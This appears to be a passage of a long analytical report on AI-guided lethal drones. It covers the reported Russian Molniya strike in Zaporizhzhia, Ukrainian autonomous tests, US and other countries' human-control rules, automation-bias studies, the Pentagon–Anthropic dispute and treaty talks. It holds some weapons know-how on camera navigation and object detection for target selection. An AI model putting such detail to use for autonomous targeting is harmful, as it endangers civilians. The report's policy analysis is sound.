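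Three days after the warning, a group of about six drones approached the city without transmitting radio signals. The fullest account is a New York Times report by Kramer (2026), *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI*. Operators had programmed one drone to fly to a gas station. It failed to clear an apartment building on the way, hit a wall and exploded near people sheltering below, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Jetson Orin-guided Russian AI drone killed three civilians in Ukraine*. The blast killed Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student who was fleeing, and two men, whom The Insider names as Oleksii Svirin, 41, and Roman Karpii, 48.

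The first official account was a little different. Ivan Fedorov, head of the region's military administration, said a drone had hit the grounds of the gas station and damaged cars there. By that evening the authorities had counted two dead and nine injured (Шподарева, 2026, *До двох зросла кількість загиблих внаслідок удару Росії по АЗС у Запоріжжі*). The exact point of impact matters because it shows whether the drone reached anything its software might have chosen, but early reports of air raids often get such details wrong, and the wall was close to the station.

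The day after the strike, Beskrestnov told NV how the AI Molniya works, in *Russia adding AI to Molniya drones, Shahed integration next* (2026). The drone navigates by camera, without satellite signals, then looks for its target and attacks. He said the software was usually YOLOv5, a free object detector.

### What the wreckage showed

A Ukrainian forensic team examined debris from this attack and others in the city. Air defence commanders and drone experts also contributed to the findings. The drones had cameras but no antennas, and each carried a Jetson Orin, a small computer that the American company Nvidia sells for a few hundred dollars. The computers weren't encrypted, and Ukrainian officials said this let them see the terrain images that kept the drones on course and code listing the types of object the drones could recognise and attack, such as propane tanks.

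Outsiders have been able to check only some of this. Several of the Russian test drones had failed to explode, and officials showed reporters the remains of two of them. The reporters photographed the computers inside, and Nvidia confirmed that they were Jetson Orins. The exiled Russian news site Meduza pointed out that the New York Times report doesn't show any remains of the fatal drone. The Insider writes that the computers came from other drones, but Kramer says the material investigators analysed included debris from the fatal attack. If The Insider is right, the claim about the fatal drone rests on its resemblance to others that Russia was flying at the same city. That would still be fairly good evidence, though weaker than finding the computer at the scene.

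Kateryna Bondar of CSIS told Kramer that the Nvidia module was "the best proof" that Russia was experimenting with autonomous AI. The code is probably better proof, because the module, a Jetson Orin, is a general-purpose computer. Ukrainian military intelligence reported in August that it had found one in a new Russian cruise missile, and a drone could use one solely to navigate by comparing the ground with stored images.

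The missing antennas don't prove that the drone chose its own target either. They rule out a pilot on a radio link, but a drone can fly to fixed coordinates without a pilot. A fibre-optic cable could also explain the radio silence, although Euromaidan Press' *Russia’s AI drone can’t be jammed or detected* (2026) reported that Russia was still testing a cable-guided Molniya in July. The code is stronger evidence because there would be little point in training a drone to recognise propane tanks unless its software was going to look for one. However, only Ukrainian officials have publicly described that code.

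Ukraine has a reason to publicise the case, because it wants allies to stop Western electronics from reaching Russian weapons factories. But its officials were also admitting that Russia had a drone they couldn't jam. Days after the strike, they announced the first confirmed shootdown of an AI Molniya, also over Zaporizhzhia. Beskrestnov said this drone had no control antenna and carried a circuit to blow it up if anyone opened the cover. Euromaidan Press named Russia's 50th Varyag brigade as the likely main operator. This evidence makes it very likely that Russia was flying Molniyas without pilots, and fairly likely that software was choosing their final targets.

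### What did the drone's software decide?

People chose the gas station, and the software was supposed to find an object there and dive at it. The code may show what the drone was meant to find, but not whether it had detected a tank before it hit the wall.

The three people who died were therefore probably not the software's target. A drone flying to fixed coordinates could have hit the same wall and killed the same people. The absence of a pilot may have mattered more than the choice of target, since a pilot watching the video might have steered over the building or turned away. But a pilot might also have hit the building, or aimed at people deliberately.

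Colonel Serhiy Minaiev, who commands the city's air defences, told Kramer, "Machines are making decisions to strike." Vadym Kushnikov, a drone expert at the Kharkiv Aviation Institute, called the drone "a preprogrammed tool trained in virtual reality to track specific objects". Kushnikov's description fits the evidence better, because Russian operators decided whether and where to strike and left a much smaller decision to the software.

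This also makes it easier to assign responsibility for the attack. A gas station is a civilian object unless it serves a military purpose. Ukrainian air defence officials say Russia repeatedly aimed its test drones at pumps and propane tanks. If this station had no military use, sending the drone there was unlawful no matter how well its software worked.

Some experts told Kramer that armies should be required to put AI in weapons, because a weapon that can examine its target is safer than a shell that can't. That might be true of software that looks for reasons not to attack, such as people standing near a tank. Software that recognises only the tank would make a drone more accurate without protecting anyone beside the tank.

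### The ten-drone test

Oleksandr Kokhanovskyy, a co-owner of the Ukrainian drone company Aero Center, told the British magazine New Scientist in June 2026 that about two years earlier Ukrainian forces had sent ten quadcopters towards the front near Bakhmut with instructions to destroy everything they encountered. Small Wars Journal's *Line Crossed?* (2026) reports that the drones killed two Russian soldiers, while the Ukrainian technology site dev.ua reports "several" killed.

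According to dev.ua, the drones were to fly 3 to 5 kilometres in about ten minutes and then switch to "Terminator mode", in which an AI model looked for targets by itself. "Whatever is found there, in this particular area, will be dead," Kokhanovskyy said. After the switch, the operators had no connection to the drones and received no video (Smith, *Fully Autonomous Killer Drones, update*).

If this happened as he describes, people chose only the area and the moment, and the software chose every target. The drones could not tell a Russian soldier from a medic or a villager unless someone had trained them to, so the attack's lawfulness would have depended almost entirely on whether the Ukrainians were right about who was in the area. If the software was built to detect people, the attack would be a much clearer case of a machine choosing whom to kill than the strike in Zaporizhzhia. If it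 was built to detect vehicles or equipment, the soldiers may have died because they were nearby.

The evidence is very thin. Kokhanovskyy sells drones and benefits if people believe they work, and no military unit has publicly backed his account. The drones sent back no video, so confirmation of the deaths would have to come from another source, such as a second drone watching the area or troops who reached the bodies. Smith and Small Wars Journal both treat the story as significant only if it is true.

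Ukraine's official position also conflicts with the story. Its rules prohibit using AI in the final stage of an attack, according to a second August article in Small Wars Journal (2026). Taken literally, the rules would forbid the terminal guidance on thousands of Ukrainian drones, so they presumably forbid software from making the final choice of target. A one-off test could have broken the rules or come before them.

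Small Wars Journal argues that the claim matters even without proof, because governments may start preparing for autonomous weapons before anyone has confirmed that an enemy is using them. This is plausible, since an army that waits for certainty could be years late. The risk is that a false report could lead an army to develop autonomous weapons that its enemy does not have.

The evidence that Ukraine has since tested such systems is better. Mykhailo Fedorov, who had recently lost his job as defence minister, told The New York Times in late July 2026 that Ukraine had tested fully autonomous drones. Meduza adds that the tests were taking place in Russian-occupied Crimea and that nobody had reported any deaths from them.

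### Libya, the V2U and the Veter

The first widely reported case dates from March 2020, when forces supporting Libya's UN-recognised government attacked those of the commander Khalifa Haftar near Tripoli. A year later, UN experts described drones hunting down Haftar's retreating troops, and named the Kargu-2, a Turkish loitering munition, as an example of a lethal autonomous weapon used there. The headlines about the first killer robot that followed were based on two paragraphs of a 548-page report, as a 2021 article republished by techyes pointed out. The experts did not identify anyone killed by a Kargu-2, or establish that software had picked the target in any particular attack. The manufacturer said an operator had to press a button before the drone could attack.

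Some experts, including the drone specialist Ulrike Franke, objected that this was not really autonomous killing. *Lethal, autonomous weapons use in Ukraine*, from the newsletter geopolemic, replies that "autonomous" doesn't mean "sentient", and that heat-seeking missiles have adjusted their own course for decades. But a pilot who fires a heat-seeking missile has usually picked the aircraft first. The reply answers anyone who thinks an autonomous weapon must be conscious, but it doesn't supply the missing evidence about what happened in Libya.

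In September 2025, Ukrainian media described the V2U, a Russian drone, as finding and attacking targets with no link to an operator. OECD's *Russian AI Drone V2U Autonomously Attacks Civilians in Ukraine*, an entry in an automated database of AI incidents, cites six articles and reports attacks on groups of people, including at a market. Several of the headlines quote the same person, Beskrestnov, so the articles are weaker confirmation than six independent sources would be. The entry lists death among the types of harm, but its summaries mention only injuries. If the V2U's software did choose to attack a market, it would be an earlier and worse case than the gas station. Beskrestnov thinks the AI Molniya uses what Russia learned from the V2U, because the two look very similar.

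The Future of Life Institute's count of Veter drones, mentioned earlier, doesn't establish who or what chose the target in any attack.

### How could the Red Cross say that no case was confirmed?

Laurent Gisel of the Red Cross spoke to journalists on 25 August, after The New York Times had published its account of the Zaporizhzhia strike. His statement, as summarized by the United Nations in *UN Geneva press briefing*, covered only weapons used to target human beings. He can still be correct even if Ukraine's whole account of the gas station is right, because that drone was searching for a tank.

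Gisel also mentioned casualties from ship defences. In October 1989, the automatic gun on the American ship El Paso shot down a target drone during an exercise, then fired again as the drone fell towards the sea. Some rounds hit another American ship, the Iwo Jima, and killed an officer. As in Zaporizhzhia, the weapon had selected an object and killed someone who was in the way, but the Zaporizhzhia victims were civilians and the operators had sent an explosive into a city.

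### What should count as the first case?

If landmines count, autonomous weapons have killed people since the nineteenth century. Claims that a strike was the first of its kind usually come with conditions that headlines leave out. Bondar called the Zaporizhzhia strike the first documented case of civilians killed by a *Russian* drone with self-targeting AI. Semafor's *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (2026) likewise limits its claim to killings by Russia. Neither statement rules out the Bakhmut test as an earlier case.

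The Bakhmut test is the leading candidate if only weapons that target people count, but it remains unproven. If weapons that select an object and kill people nearby also count, the ship's gun did this decades earlier.

It is harder to say whether sending a weapon to a chosen place counts as choosing its target. If it always did, no weapon would be autonomous, because people choose a place for every weapon they launch. If it never did, a missile that people aim at one ship would count as autonomous just because its software selects which part of the hull to hit. A sensible test is whether the place contains things that the person would want to treat differently. It makes little difference which part of a warship a missile hits, but a gas station may contain tanks, parked cars and a shop full of customers, and a strip of land several kilometres away may contain almost anything.

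By that test, the Zaporizhzhia drone was probably an autonomous weapon, though its list of possible targets was short. Nobody picked the object it would hit, and nobody could call it off.

### Türk's response

Volker Türk, the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights, had warned about such weapons before the strike. According to the German broadcaster DW, he told the Human Rights Council in June 2026 that the UN had long opposed developing lethal autonomous weapons, and added, "This reality is now upon us". On 7 September he said he was "horrified by reports" that fully autonomous Russian drones had killed three Ukrainians, and noted that Ukraine had reportedly tested such weapons too. In the same speech, recorded in the United Nations' *HRC63* (2026), he joined calls for an urgent ban on weapons that can take lives "without human involvement".

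Türk was responding to the reports and did not present an investigation by his own office, so his speech adds no evidence about the strike. His phrase is also less precise than Gisel's, because people were involved in the strike. They built, programmed and launched the drone that hit Zaporizhzhia, and they chose the gas station, but no one could see what the drone was about to hit. In November, the week before states met in Geneva to review the weapons convention, Türk again called for binding rules and said that machines must not decide over human life (Haberler, *BM İnsan Hakları Yüksek Komiseri Türk, otonom silahlara acil bağlayıcı kural istedi*, 2026).

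The drones may provide better evidence if Russia uses more of them. Beskrestnov told NV that Ukraine was shooting down 30,000 Molniyas of all kinds a month, and he expected Russia to put AI on its larger Shahed drones next. The drones that struck Kyiv on 2 December used autonomous guidance, but that can mean either navigating without satellites or choosing a target. Investigators would again need to recover a readable computer to tell which.

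## Does approval by a person amount to control?

Approval by a person amounts to control only if that person has enough time and information to spot a bad target and is willing to overrule the software. In August 2026, none of the four countries had a public rule that guaranteed these conditions. The American rule was the most detailed, but it didn't require a person to approve each strike. Experiments show that people often accept a machine's recommendation without checking it enough, a tendency called automation bias. Some kinds of training and information reduce it.

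### The American rule

The Pentagon's rule on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, first issued in 2012. The version in force in August 2026, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), requires designers of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to let troops exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force.

The Harvard Human Rights Clinic's *New US Policy on Autonomous Weapons Flawed* objects that the directive doesn't make clear what level of human judgment is appropriate. The vagueness has some justification, since a sailor supervising an anti-missile gun has seconds to act, while an officer planning a strike on a building may have days. But it also allows very different arrangements. The Air Force's promise that a person will decide on every shot from its uncrewed jets meets the requirement, and so might an operator who can only interrupt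 a drone that has already picked a target. Before the 2023 revision, the phrase "human in the loop" never appeared in Pentagon policy, according to CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*. The revised policy doesn't require a human in the loop either.

Other parts of the directive are more concrete. Testers must try a weapon in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts. The weapon must finish its attack within the time and area its commander intended. If it can't, it must stop or request input from an operator. Its controls must make clear which steps the operator performs and which the machine performs.

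An autonomous weapon also needs approval from three senior officials before formal development starts, and again from three before troops receive it. A weapon that has already passed needs a new review if its software, missions, surroundings or targets change substantially. The directive exempts four groups from this review:

- semi-autonomous weapons with no mode in which they are meant to work autonomously
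- supervised autonomous weapons that defend bases or crewed ships and vehicles against sudden or massed attacks, by striking objects such as missiles
- supervised autonomous weapons that defend deployed drones or uncrewed vessels by striking objects
- autonomous weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic means against objects

An attack drone with a target lock is therefore exempt from review if a pilot always picks the target. An uncrewed jet would need a review if an update let it choose targets and fire by itself. No exemption covers an autonomous weapon meant to attack people, so the Pentagon could build one only with the senior approvals. The Harvard clinic points out that high-level officials can waive the review in cases of "urgent military need".

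Michael Horowitz, the Pentagon official responsible for the 2023 version, told reporters that it "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system", as Breaking Defense reported. He added that it doesn't cover early research and field experiments.

The first exemption depends on what a weapon is meant to do. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* notes that the military already fields some weapons that can operate fully autonomously, and that only doctrine and policy keep them semi-autonomous. A person's control over these weapons rests on an instruction, which a commander could change within hours. The directive would then call for a review, but a commander in battle may not wait for one.

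The directive also excludes mines, cyber weapons, unarmed vehicles and anything that isn't a weapon system. The last exclusion matters most because it seems to cover Maven, which proposes targets but can't fire. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that the Pentagon should treat the whole chain of software, from finding a target to striking it, as a weapon system. That would bring the directive closer to the stage where software has the most influence. It would also create a lot of work for reviewers, since targeting software changes much more often than a missile does.

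### The rewrite that Trump ordered

The Pentagon was due to update the directive by 3 September 2026, soon after the UN appeal. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which Trump signed on 5 June, set the 90-day deadline and ordered a review every year after that. No new version appears to have become public by early December.

The memorandum is mainly about adopting AI faster. It also requires AI systems to be controllable, which it defines as the ability to monitor a system's operation and results and to correct the system when necessary. This is a weaker standard than requiring approval before each strike, because a person can meet it by noticing a mistaken attack and preventing the next one.

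In June the Senate's armed services committee included its own rules on AI and autonomous weapons in its draft of the annual defence policy bill, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). The draft keeps the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" but adds that operators must be able to supervise a system, intervene and take manual control. It would ban the use of AI for any decision to launch a nuclear weapon. The committee also urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of autonomy and AI.

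The most useful part of the draft may be its requirement to keep records of the data and logic behind target selection. Together with records of officers' decisions, these could help investigators determine how often people reject the software's proposals and whether they reject the right ones. The draft also relies on the Pentagon's independent testing office to check that systems work against an adaptive enemy. The Pentagon's 2027 budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds, in addition to the earlier staff cuts.

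The bill was not yet final on 22 October, when the Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* urged lawmakers to include strong safeguards.

### India, Ukraine and China

India's armed forces launched their framework for evaluating trustworthy AI in October 2024. Its five headings are reliability and robustness, safety and security, transparency, fairness, and privacy. These are mostly qualities of the software, so a program could do well on all five and still give an officer only ten seconds to approve a strike. The policy for all three services that Pubby reported in March 2026 addresses human control more directly, because it calls for "meaningful human oversight" of lethal autonomous weapons. Public accounts of that policy don't make clear whether a person must approve each attack or only send the weapon out.

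Ukraine's reported ban on AI in the final stage of an attack is the most strictly worded rule in any of the four countries, though it presumably covers only the final choice of target. Even read that way, the ban may be inconsistent with the drones that, according to the defence ministry, detect a target by themselves and act on their "mission logic". A 2024 government white paper on regulating AI left out defence, and no known public Ukrainian text is as detailed as Directive 3000.09.

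China has published papers for diplomats, including one from 2021 that calls on all countries to keep weapons under human control. It has no known public directive that tells its own officers who must approve an attack or which weapons need a special review. The PLA may well have secret rules. Because outsiders can't see any such rules, they can't judge whether the "order dispatch" software that two of its officers proposed would be allowed to assign strikes by itself.

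### A hundred targets in an hour

Nick Mottern, who campaigns against armed drones, expects every army to say that a human is in ultimate control. But he says the software will find the target, select the weapon and present the person with every element of the decision (Inter Press Service, *Autonomous Weapons*, 2026). Witnesses told Congress in September that human approval might not ensure control, because AI shortens the time in which anyone can intervene (Oliverio, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*, 2026).

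The time available for review matters. Suppose software proposes 100 targets and three officers have one hour to review them. Together they have 180 minutes, or an average of 1.8 minutes for each target. If the rules require two officers to check every target separately, each check can last an average of only 54 seconds.

In 1.8 minutes, an officer can look at the picture and check its date, but probably can't request a new drone flight, find out who has been using a building or get a lawyer's considered opinion. If a careful check takes ten minutes, the three officers can do 18 in the hour. Checking the whole list that carefully within the hour would take about 17 officers.

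The officers don't have to divide their time equally. If 70 of the targets are tanks in open country and take 30 seconds each, the officers spend 35 minutes on them and have almost five minutes for each of the other 30. This is sensible, and experienced staffs surely do something like it. But some targets are harder to judge than they look. A sharp image makes a military building easy to approve as a target, even if the army moved out last year and a clinic moved in.

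One soldier reported a pace of 45 seconds per target with Maven, less than half the time in this example. The checks may still have been adequate, because other people may have examined the same targets earlier or later. A commander therefore can't tell how good a check was just from a click on "approve".

### How often do people give way to a machine?

More time won't help much if people trust the software too readily. In a classic experiment published in 1999 by Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick, 80 students did a simulated flying task, some with a computer that watched the instruments and warned them of problems. When the computer failed to give a warning, the students using it noticed 59% of the events, compared with 97% for those without it. When it gave a wrong recommendation, students followed it about 65% of the time, even though their instruments contradicted it.

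In 2024, Colin Holbrook of the University of California, Merced, and colleagues studied a task closer to military decisions. More than 500 people took part in two experiments, either in a laboratory or online. They saw a quick series of pictures, each with a symbol for friend or enemy. One picture then reappeared without its symbol, and they had to decide whether to fire a missile at it. After they chose, a robot gave its opinion, and they could change their decision.

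The robot's opinions were random, but people reversed their decision in most cases where it disagreed with them (about two-thirds in the online experiment). Their first choices were right about 70% of the time and their final choices only about 50%, which is no better than chance.

These results would be alarming if they carried over to officers reviewing a target list. Suppose 20 of 100 proposed targets are mistakes. An officer who spots 70% of the mistakes would reject 14 targets. If the officer then gave way to the software on two-thirds of those 14, only about 5 would be rejected, and about 15 mistaken targets would stay on the list.

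The real figure is probably better than that, because a targeting officer can look again. The participants' pictures had disappeared by the time the robot spoke, so they had only a shaky memory to compare with its advice. Deferring can also be sensible. A person who is right 70% of the time should often defer to an adviser who is right 95% of the time. The participants' mistake was to trust a worthless adviser, and they had little chance to find out that it was worthless.

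Similar mistakes have happened in combat. In March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot air-defence system classified a British Tornado jet as an enemy missile. The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire. They accepted the classification and approved the attack, which killed both airmen in the jet.

### What reduces automation bias

People don't always trust machines too much. Michael Horowitz, who had overseen the directive, and Lauren Kahn published a much larger experiment in 2024. They asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile, with advice from either a person or an AI. People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those with a little knowledge were the most prone to automation bias, which levelled off among those who knew the most. A short introductory course could make officers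 more prone to this bias if it gives them confidence in the software without much understanding of how it fails.

Telling people how reliable the software is can help. In a 2009 experiment by Lu Wang, Greg Jamieson and Justin Hollands, 24 people did a simulated combat task with a device that identified friendly soldiers. The device's reliability varied, and the half of the participants who were told how reliable it was adjusted their reliance on it more appropriately. An army can give its soldiers this information only if it knows how reliable its software is where they are fighting. Recognition software can do far worse in snow or an unfamiliar landscape than it did in testing.

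Seeing a system fail also helps, but only partly. Elin Bahner, Anke-Dorothea Hüper and Dietrich Manzey trained 24 engineering students in 2008 to run a simulated life-support system with a diagnostic aid. Students who had seen the aid make mistakes during training checked its later advice more thoroughly, but they weren't clearly less likely to follow a wrong diagnosis. Some people evidently look at the right evidence without changing their minds.

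Skitka and colleagues found in 2000 that students made fewer such errors when they knew they would have to justify their accuracy or overall performance. Students who had to answer for other things, such as speed, didn't improve in the same way. This is a warning for a headquarters that praises its staff for the number of targets they process.

In a 2025 trial by Ihsan Qazi and colleagues, 44 doctors in Pakistan diagnosed six written cases with advice from a language model. All had taken a 20-hour course on AI. For half of the doctors, the advice contained deliberate errors in three of the cases. Those doctors averaged 73%, compared with 85% for doctors who got sound advice, a difference of 14 percentage points after statistical adjustment. Diagnosing a patient differs from choosing a target, and the doctors weren't under fire, but the bad advice misled them even though they were experts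 who knew that AI makes mistakes.

Most of the evidence comes from students and members of the public, so it may not apply to experienced officers. An army could measure the problem in its own staff by slipping known false targets into exercises and counting how many the officers reject. Airports already test their security screeners in a similar way, using software that inserts pictures of weapons into X-ray images of bags.

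### The military reply

Defenders of military AI can fairly answer that people make terrible mistakes without it. In July 1988 the American warship Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people on board. Crew members believed the aircraft was descending towards them to attack, although the ship's computer system had correctly recorded that it was climbing.

In *We Shot the Wrong People* (2026), Ray Ramos, a former US Army Ranger, describes a smaller mistake of his own, made during a long firefight in Afghanistan in 2009. Radio intercepts indicated that enemy fighters were close, his snipers reported movement, and his machine-gun team confirmed it. He gave permission to fire, and his men fired on the wrong location. Two Rangers were wounded.

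Ramos thinks software that compared the reports and flagged contradictions might have changed the outcome. He still wants a person to decide in close combat, where a figure in a window may be hanging out laundry or preparing to shoot, because he thinks AI lacks the judgement to read intent. He accepts that autonomous weapons may work in emptier places such as the open ocean or high altitude. His story supports using such software better than it supports relying on human judgement in close combat. His own judgement failed even though he had several sources, perhaps because men who have just heard that the enemy is near are more likely to see an enemy.

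Armies could combine the strengths of people and software by letting the software object to an attack but never propose one. Automation bias would then push officers towards holding fire. This would sometimes let a real enemy escape, which in a fight can get soldiers killed, so armies are unlikely to adopt this rule everywhere. It would make most sense for planned strikes on buildings, where an hour's delay usually does little harm.

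Militaries also reply that people can control a weapon before launch by limiting where it searches, for how long and for what. *The Governance Of AI-Driven Systems For The Military* (Zampaglione, Fukai Sanchez and Castro, 2026) includes oversight throughout a system's life and constraints on its design among the ways to keep people in control. Directive 3000.09 similarly sets limits on time and area.

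Such limits can work better than a hurried approval. Suppose an autonomous weapon watches a road on which 20 civilian vehicles pass each hour, and its software mistakes 2% of them for military trucks. It will make an average of 2.4 such mistakes in six hours and about 0.07 in ten minutes. Cutting the search from six hours to ten minutes would therefore remove about 97% of the expected mistakes. An officer approving each match over the full six hours would have to catch 97% of the mistakes to do as well, and the experiments above give little reason to expect that.

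The calculation depends on the commander knowing the traffic. If a column of refugees turns onto the road, the weapon could hit them even within ten minutes, unless someone is watching and can still stop it. Limits set in advance are therefore a good substitute for hasty approval where conditions change slowly. In a town, they also require a working radio link and an attentive operator. Jamming can cut the link, and an operator with many other targets to review may not be paying attention.

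### The Pentagon and Anthropic

In 2026 the Pentagon and Anthropic, the American company that makes the AI model Claude, fought in court over who sets these limits. Anthropic had signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026).

Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) gives a chronology based on the appeal court's opinion. Anthropic had loosened its terms for national security work but still prohibited "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans". In January 2026 Hegseth ordered the Pentagon to write "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. On 24 February he met Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and gave the company three days to accept. It refused on 26 February.

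On 3 March Hegseth formally declared that using Claude in Pentagon systems was a significant supply chain risk. On 6 March the Pentagon ordered its staff to remove Anthropic's products as soon as practical and within 180 days, by 2 September.

Anthropic was asking for more than American policy requires. Directive 3000.09 doesn't prohibit autonomous weapons, so "any lawful use" could include using Claude in one that had passed the senior review. Anthropic's contract would have barred the use of Claude even in that weapon.

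The Pentagon's case was also about control. A commander who can't be sure software will work when needed doesn't fully control it either. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" to stop it doing work the Pentagon considered authorised (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). That is a serious concern about any supplier that can update its software remotely. It is a weaker argument against a restriction written into a contract, because the Pentagon could read the restriction beforehand and buy another model for the forbidden tasks.

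Trump's June memorandum turned the Pentagon's position into wider policy. It tells national security agencies to ensure that no company can disable an AI system they depend on, or materially change it without the government's knowledge and approval. Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* (2026) describes it as ordering an end to contracts with AI companies that want to limit how the government uses their products. The text is a little narrower, since it applies to companies that have repeatedly acted against the policy and allows exceptions of up to a year.

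Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had used two different laws against it. In August a federal judge in California found that the Pentagon had illegally punished the company for criticising its views on AI. On 25 September an appeals court in Washington ruled 2–1 for the Pentagon under the other law. That ruling let the Pentagon keep removing Claude and barring contractors from using it in Pentagon work. Anthropic said it disagreed and was considering further review. Neither court was deciding whether the military may let an AI model choose whom to attack.

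## What did the four countries support or resist in the treaty talks?

The United States opposed a binding treaty on autonomous weapons more openly than the other three countries. China said it could accept a ban, but defined the banned weapons so narrowly that few armies would want them. India preferred to keep the talks in a forum where any state can block a decision. Ukraine seems to have mainly wanted to avoid limits that Russia would ignore. None of the four was among the seven countries that proposed treaty negotiations in November 2026. States agreed only to spend two more years working on possible rules.

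### Consensus in Geneva, majority votes in New York

The CCW has 128 member states, which decide by consensus, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). A proposal fails if one of them formally objects. The United States, China, India, Ukraine, Russia and Israel are all members, so any of them can block a treaty or a decision to start negotiating one. Supporters of a proposal therefore tend to weaken it until nobody objects.

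A state's silence in Geneva is poor evidence that it supports a proposal. If Russia is certain to block the proposal, a government that dislikes it just as much can stay quiet and avoid criticism.

The UN General Assembly in New York has 193 members and usually decides by majority vote, with a two-thirds majority for important questions. Abstentions don't count as votes. The Assembly's resolutions don't bind states, but it can call a conference to negotiate a treaty and let that conference decide by vote.

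In March 2013 Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked the Arms Trade Treaty at a UN conference that worked by consensus. Supporters then took the text to the General Assembly, which adopted it days later by 154 votes to 3. China and India abstained.

But a majority can't bind a state that refuses to join a treaty. In 2017, 122 states voted for a treaty banning nuclear weapons, and no nuclear-armed state has joined it. Defenders of the CCW argue that a treaty on autonomous weapons would do little unless the countries that make these weapons joined. They are partly right, but a treaty can also influence states that don't join it. The United States never joined the 1997 treaty against anti-personnel mines, yet its forces hardly used any after the 1991 Gulf War.

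By August 2026 more than 70 states had said they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the experts' draft, according to Stop Killer Robots (2026), an international campaign for a treaty. Of these, 66 were CCW members, or 52% of the membership. That would be enough to win a simple majority vote, but the CCW works by consensus, so any member could still block negotiations.

### How the four voted in the General Assembly

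The General Assembly passed its first resolution on autonomous weapons in 2023, on a proposal from Austria. The table shows the votes in the Assembly's First Committee, where all members vote on disarmament resolutions before they go to the full Assembly.

| Year | For | Against | Abstained | United States | China | India | Ukraine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 164 | 5 | 8 | For | Abstained | Against | For |
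| 2024 | 161 | 3 | 13 | For | Unconfirmed | Probably abstained | Probably abstained |
| 2025 | 156 | 5 | 8 | Against | Abstained | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed |

The count in Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* matches none of these votes, so it is probably from a 2026 vote. The four countries' positions in that vote are unconfirmed.

A vote in favour didn't commit a government to much. In 2023 the Assembly asked the Secretary-General to collect states' views, in 2024 it arranged informal consultations in New York, and in 2025 it urged CCW members to finish their draft with a view to future negotiations. A state could vote for all three resolutions and still oppose a treaty. The United States, under President Joe Biden, voted for the first two while opposing a treaty.

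The United States switched its vote in 2025, after Trump returned to office, but the resolution had also moved closer to calling for a treaty. The vote alone doesn't show which change mattered more.

### What each government wanted

**United States.** American diplomats argue that the law of war already covers autonomous weapons, as it covers rifles and bombs. In a 2018 paper for the expert group, they added that automation could reduce civilian harm, for example by making weapons more accurate. They have resisted "human control" as a legal standard and prefer "human judgment", the term in the Pentagon's directive. In their view, a commander who understands a weapon and decides where to use it has exercised judgment even if software later picks the target.

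This argument works well for conduct that is already plainly illegal. A new treaty would not make it any more unlawful to attack a market. The argument works less well where the law is unclear, such as on how long a weapon may search without supervision. One army could set the limit at ten minutes and another at ten hours, and both could claim to be following the law.

The United States supports voluntary standards. In 2023 it launched a political declaration on the responsible military use of AI. More than 50 states have endorsed it, including Ukraine but not China or India.

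**China.** China told the expert group in 2018 that it favoured a ban on the use of fully autonomous lethal weapons, though not on developing them. In a paper that year it described such a weapon by five features:

- It is lethal.
- No human intervenes or exercises control at any point in its operation.
- Nobody can stop it once it has started.
- It kills or maims regardless of the conditions or the target.
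- It learns from its surroundings and can develop beyond what people expect.

Hardly any weapon would have all five. An army gains little from a machine that it can't stop and that attacks regardless of the target, and using one would already be illegal. A loitering munition that searches a given area for one type of vehicle wouldn't fit the description, even if nobody approved the strike.

In 2022 China divided autonomous weapons into unacceptable ones, which had much the same five features, and acceptable ones, which stay under human control and can be suspended at any time. Many real weapons would fit neither description. For example, nobody can suspend a drone that is searching for targets after jamming cuts its link, but the drone doesn't attack indiscriminately or teach itself new abilities.

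China's proposal is more than a diplomatic gesture because China, unlike the United States, accepts in principle that some weapons need their own ban. But the proposal would require China to give up very little.

**India.** India chaired the expert group in its first two years, 2017 and 2018, and has defended the CCW ever since. It voted against the 2023 resolution, saying that the CCW was the right forum and that a second process would duplicate its work. It also considers a binding treaty premature while states disagree about how to define the weapons.

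Definitions were still in dispute in 2023, but the experts have since agreed on one. Indian diplomats also warn that rules could widen the technological gap between countries. India has refused for decades to sign the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which allows nuclear weapons only to states that tested one before 1967. It may fear that rules on autonomous weapons will similarly take effect after the leading armies have them but before India does. India has adopted a policy that embraces autonomous weapons, although the same fear could be a reason to favour strict limits on every country.

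**Ukraine.** Ukraine has been less prominent in the talks than the other three countries. Its votes suggest caution rather than outright opposition. In January 2023 Mykhailo Fedorov, then Ukraine's digital minister, told the Associated Press that fully autonomous killer drones were "a logical and inevitable next step".

Ukraine's experience with landmines helps explain its caution. It joined the 1997 mine treaty, but Russia did not, and Russian forces have laid huge numbers of mines in Ukraine. In June 2025 President Zelenskyy signed a decree to withdraw from the treaty, but under its terms a state at war can't complete its withdrawal until the fighting ends. Joining an autonomous weapons treaty with a similar clause during the war would be risky for Ukraine unless Russia also joined and complied.

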